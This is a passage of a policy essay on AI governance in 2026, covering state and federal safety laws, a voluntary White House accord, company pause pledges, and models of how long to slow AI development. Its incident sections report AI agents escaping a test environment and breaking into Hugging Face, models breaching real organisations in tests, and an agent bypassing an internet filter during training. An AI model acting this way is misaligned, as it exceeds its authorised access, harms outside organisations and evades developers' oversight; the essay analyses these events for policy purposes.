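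They still differ over marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Bommasani's group wants research to focus on it. Casper and colleagues cite the investor Martin Casado, who opposes any new kind of regulation until people understand the marginal risks. Marginal risk is worth measuring, but nobody can measure it for a system that doesn't exist yet. Requiring that understanding before any new rule would delay even the reporting that could help researchers estimate the risk.

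Casper and colleagues may underestimate the cost of process regulation. They call the extra paperwork practically negligible for a company that a threshold catches by accident, but a large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more sales than a small one. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulated firms influence rules more than the public does because each firm has more at stake.

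More information can also make regulators more dependent on industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to US agencies on AI policy, describes the danger of "information capture". Companies can gain control over a decision by submitting more technical material than officials can assess independently. A reporting law therefore needs to fund staff who can assess the reports.

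### California's veto and its second attempt

California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined both kinds of regulation. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to be able to shut their models down. It would also have produced evidence by requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

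Casper and colleagues present the veto as a demand for evidence, which was only part of Newsom's reasoning. He wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science, but he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. He also agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

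Newsom's veto stopped the reports and audits along with the restrictions, although his objections applied much more strongly to the restrictions. If legislators had put the two parts in separate bills, he could have vetoed the restrictions and still signed the bill requiring reports and audits.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., June 2025) treated modelling, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed. It recommended more transparency, independent assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

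Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, that September, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their risk assessments in the report, and must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

Developers report other information only to the state. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents.

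These rules give California much more information than it had in 2024, but the companies still produce nearly all of it. Each large developer writes the framework that others will judge it by, and SB 53 dropped the audits that SB 1047 would have required. Whistleblower protection is a partial check, because an employee can tell the authorities if a company's published account is false.

### New York and Illinois

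New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, so officials will learn of some incidents up to 12 days earlier than California requires, though an early report may contain little more than the fact that something went wrong. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report.

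Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028. An audit can reveal whether a company follows its own framework, which a regulator cannot tell from reading the framework. Audits under SB 1047 would have started two years earlier, so the veto delayed this kind of evidence by at least that long. The delay leaves time to train auditors and agree on what they should check. But an audit in 2028 will come too late to inform decisions about the models companies are building now.

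### The case against state laws

Opponents of state regulation argue that fifty states could produce fifty different sets of rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time. The White House also argued in March that conflicting state laws would undermine America's ability to lead in AI, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

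This objection is much stronger against substantive rules than against reporting rules. If one state required a safety feature that another prohibited, no company could sell the same model in both. But a company that reports an incident within 72 hours can meet both New York's deadline and California's ordinary deadline with nearly the same report. Fifty reporting laws would still be a nuisance, particularly if each defined an incident differently.

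A better argument for federal rules is that federal officials can combine developers' reports with intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programmes, which a state emergency office may never see. This is a reason for Congress to require federal reporting, but not a reason to end state reporting before Congress has done so.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The Senate had already rejected a broader measure that July, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

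In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. For three years, federal law would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the proposal's duties for developers appear to draw on the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

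The draft would produce better evidence than California's law in one respect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have $300 million over three years to oversee these requirements.

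The audits and the main limits on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. States could then legislate again, but they would have missed three years of experience, and the federal audits would stop just as officials had several rounds of results to compare.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

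At the Washington panel where Huddleston spoke, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said that federal preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Waiting for more evidence could therefore put Congress in the Collingridge dilemma.

### The White House accord

The federal government eventually chose a voluntary measure. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

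The accord could produce useful evidence sooner than Illinois will, because companies can hire auditors without waiting for 2028. It could also help auditors develop common methods before a law depends on them. But no law requires the companies to show the results to a regulator or the public. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary disclosure can mislead, since a company can choose to publish only what makes it look good. Under the accord, a company could keep a critical audit private or change auditors, even though a critical audit is the kind of evidence a government most needs.

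### Did the incidents of 2026 change policy?

The signing followed a summer of serious incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can harm outsiders without being told to, so that risk is no longer hypothetical. They are much weaker evidence about the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because we can't tell from a break-in at a software company how likely an agent is to cause deaths, or whether existing safeguards would stop it.

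They also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A company could therefore argue that it did not have to report a break-in that injured no one. The definition can thus exclude near misses, which can provide evidence before anyone is hurt.

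The breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any release to customers. Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill would leave states free to regulate AI after release but take away much of their power over these earlier stages. Federal audits could cover those stages, but only if Congress approves them.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. The company and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August, 37 days later. Those reports were valuable, but OpenAI largely decided what outsiders could examine and when.

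Governments responded mainly by seeking information. The European Commission used its new powers under the AI Act to demand information from both companies. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI developers, but this had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

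New binding rules caused by the incidents are harder to find. The three state laws came out of earlier debates, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced a week after Hugging Face's announcement but came from a draft published in June. Public concern also predated the incidents. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The British government's September update on AI policy still listed no bill on the most capable models.

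OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. This may have been a sincere response to the breach, but a national law could also free the company from stricter state laws. The White House had the new evidence and a leading developer's support for legislation, yet it still chose a voluntary accord. Lack of evidence was therefore not the only obstacle to a federal law.

The incidents may have had more effect on legislators' plans. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A new bipartisan group of House members plans to investigate AI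 failures and advise Congress on its response.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't separate worries about dangerous AI from complaints about data centres, so it cannot show how much the breach mattered to voters. Congress may also spend part of 2027 deciding which committee should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their committees.

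Legislators could have decided earlier how they would respond to such evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* points out that the main AI frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information would lead to it, so people can argue after every incident that the evidence is still insufficient. An if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears, would leave less room for that argument. For example, California could have written into SB 53 that annual audits would become compulsory as soon as any developer's system broke into an outside organisation without permission. Its legislators would not have needed to agree in 2025 on how likely such a break-in was.

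## Can a slowdown of AI be prepared before it is needed?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

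Preparing a slowdown in advance applies the idea of option value to the pace of AI development. Governments would now create the means to slow development and decide later whether to use them. A slowdown would need a measurable trigger, a way to check that companies comply, an authority that can act, and rivals who accept the same terms.

Checking compliance is partly possible today. Large data centres are hard to hide, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one. But safety research is much harder to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A company could relabel its capability research as safety research and claim to have stopped.

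The US government has also shown that it can intervene in AI releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The officials acted with few rules and little transparency, so companies had no published criteria for predicting the next intervention.

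Binding rival companies to a slowdown is probably the hardest part of preparing one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

### Promises to pause

Holden Karnofsky made the case for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get such help from it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. People who disagree about whether AI will ever have this ability can still agree on the commitment, because it is a small burden if the ability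 never appears. Developers can also use the commitment to see which safeguards to work on.

Anthropic had made such a promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

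In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In 2023, nobody knew how much Anthropic would have to give up to keep its pledge. Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards that its most advanced future models would need, and it could not know how close its rivals would be when it built those models. This uncertainty made the pledge easier to make, much as the veil of uncertainty makes rules easier to agree on. But no outsider could enforce the pledge, so Anthropic was free to withdraw it once the likely sacrifice became clearer.

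Commitments that demand less of companies have lasted better. When companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, they could still release their models. The record suggests that companies keep a voluntary promise as long as keeping it harms their business less than breaking it would harm their reputation. Pausing in the middle of a race can easily harm a company more than breaking its promise would.

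A company can limit its losses by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will always refuse. The criticism is fair as long as nobody can check what the rivals are doing. If inspectors could check, and every company made such a pledge, the pledges could take effect together.

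Companies also delay models without having promised to. According to Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay began the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge. It may have been more useful than the pledge, but no rival or government could have counted on it beforehand.

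### The proposals of 2026

In July, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for an international deal to slow the development of superintelligence. They wanted it to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The group's proposals for the United States, published in August, are more specific. As Gan describes them, they offer four options:

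- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent;
- a delay of, for example, nine months before companies may use a new model for AI research;
- a cap on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may cause, for example 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

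The example shares would leave only 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. The cap would still allow considerable risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 30 percent.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, as regulators do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian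 states.

He accepted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. That month, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that neither company is providing that full access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious weakness in Amodei's plan, because every other part of it depends on outsiders being able to see what a company is doing.

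At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time.

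Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short and thinks development should stop. He supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

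The United States and China have agreed on less. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that they plan to hold regular talks in addition to their channel for AI incidents. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several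 weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

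Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident forced the decision. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders had not seen the original date, so they cannot confirm the delay.

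The pauses show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to, which weakens the claim that stopping is impractical. But OpenAI was responding to agents that had escaped its control, and an unreliable product is also bad for business. A pause to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared would be harder to justify to investors. Each company also decided on its own when to restart.

| Measure | Trigger | Who checks | Who can enforce it | Are rivals bound? |
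|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's pauses | An incident that has already happened | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each new frontier model | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Each new frontier model | Evaluators inside companies | US government | In the United States |
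| AI Futures Project's cap | Risk above 1 percent a month | Outside assessors | US government | In the United States |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not specified | Tools that nobody has built yet | Governments | Internationally, if they agree |

### The case against slowing down

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. The newspaper had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wants China's cooperation but also wants to keep advanced chips from it. If both governments believe a slowdown would help the other side, neither is likely to propose one.

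Amodei accepts part of the American objection. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He disagrees with Trump about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). His argument works if most of the harm from a company's mistakes falls on the company itself, but not for harm to outsiders, which a company has less reason to prevent.

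Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

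Koh and Sanguanmoo use their model to recommend a speed limit, but the model doesn't show where to set it. Gan asks whether a government could promise to keep the danger of AI below a ceiling and also keep any delay short enough to stay ahead of a rival.

Gan's numerical example uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent.

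In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The danger in any month is:

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model as capable as the current one, k is the danger of each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger halves whenever S rises by about 0.69. Slowing down means spending more months at each level of capability, which adds to the danger from h and leaves the total danger from k unchanged. A slowdown therefore reduces the total danger only if it produces enough extra safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure.

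Gan sets the ceiling at about 5 percent a month for three companies together and allows a delay of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can stay under the ceiling without exceeding the allowed delay.

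Under one policy that can keep them, the company spends a year only on safety research and then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by then capability research needs only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety.

This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

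A ceiling on the danger offers weak protection by itself. If the danger stayed just below the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The chance is much lower under Gan's policy because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Slowing down can even be harmful. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research enough to add a year to development raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by about 17 points, because most of the delay comes near the end of development, when the models are most dangerous.

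A government could also increase safety research without delaying any advance in AI, by shifting computing power to it from customers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), estimates that doing this early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. For the same loss of service to customers, the best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered that chance by less than one additional percentage point. A government willing to take more computing power from customers would have a stronger reason to slow capability research too.

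Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the danger. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces that danger. A government would need this measurement before it could promise both safety and a short delay, and it could fund the work without slowing any company down.

### Should a pause come early or late?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes into account that people die of other causes while they wait, which Gan leaves out. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and cures ageing. Launching it immediately would then lengthen their expected lives as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

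People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. With a life expectancy of 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of people die each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk from safety research outweighs those deaths. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. The remaining risk is then about 19 percent, and another year would remove only about 2 percentage points. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is 3.9 years.

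A 19 percent chance of killing everyone is acceptable in this model largely because the model leaves out future generations. Anyone who counts them would probably wait much longer. Bostrom says that other considerations matter too and leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work.

He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. In many of his scenarios, developers should finish the system quickly and pause briefly before releasing it.

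In Gan's basic scenario, by contrast, the best time to pause is at the start. Pausing for 12 months and moving the freed research capacity to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Gan and Bostrom disagree because they assume that the danger begins at different times. Bostrom assumes that researchers can study the system safely until it is launched, whereas for Gan a capable model is dangerous as soon as it exists, so a late pause prolongs people's exposure to it.

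Gan's answer changes if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier safety knowledge is lost along the way. In that case, the best pause starts after about nine months. Experiments on whether today's safety methods still work on stronger models would therefore help governments decide when to start a pause.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work to the military. A temporary pause could also become permanent. These are good reasons for any agreement to include an end date and conditions for restarting.

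He also warns that computing power could build up during a pause and cause a dangerous surge afterwards. In Gan's model, however, the extra computing power can help. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. But this assumes that a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, which people who worry about a surge doubt.

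### How much leverage remains?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive still differ by decades. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition, so the two forecasts aren't for quite the same event.

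Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of advanced AI arriving is the same every year. A median of late 2032 then means about an 11 percent chance each year, and a median of 2050 about 3 percent. If governments needed three years to prepare a way to slow AI development and started now, they would have a 70 percent chance of being ready in time on the earlier forecast and 91 percent on the later one. Starting two years later would reduce these chances to 56 and 86 percent, a drop of 14 percentage points on the earlier forecast and 5 on the later one.

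Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a system for slowing AI that takes three years to build would come too late for that danger. Governments would have to rely on what already exists, such as export controls, the evaluators inside companies, and the companies' own willingness to stop.

Leverage also depends on how far ahead the leading country is. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's example, if the leader can delay for 12 months, safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. If the leader can delay for only six months, the minimum rises to 72 percent. If an agreement with the rival made a two-year delay possible,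 the minimum would fall to 41 percent.
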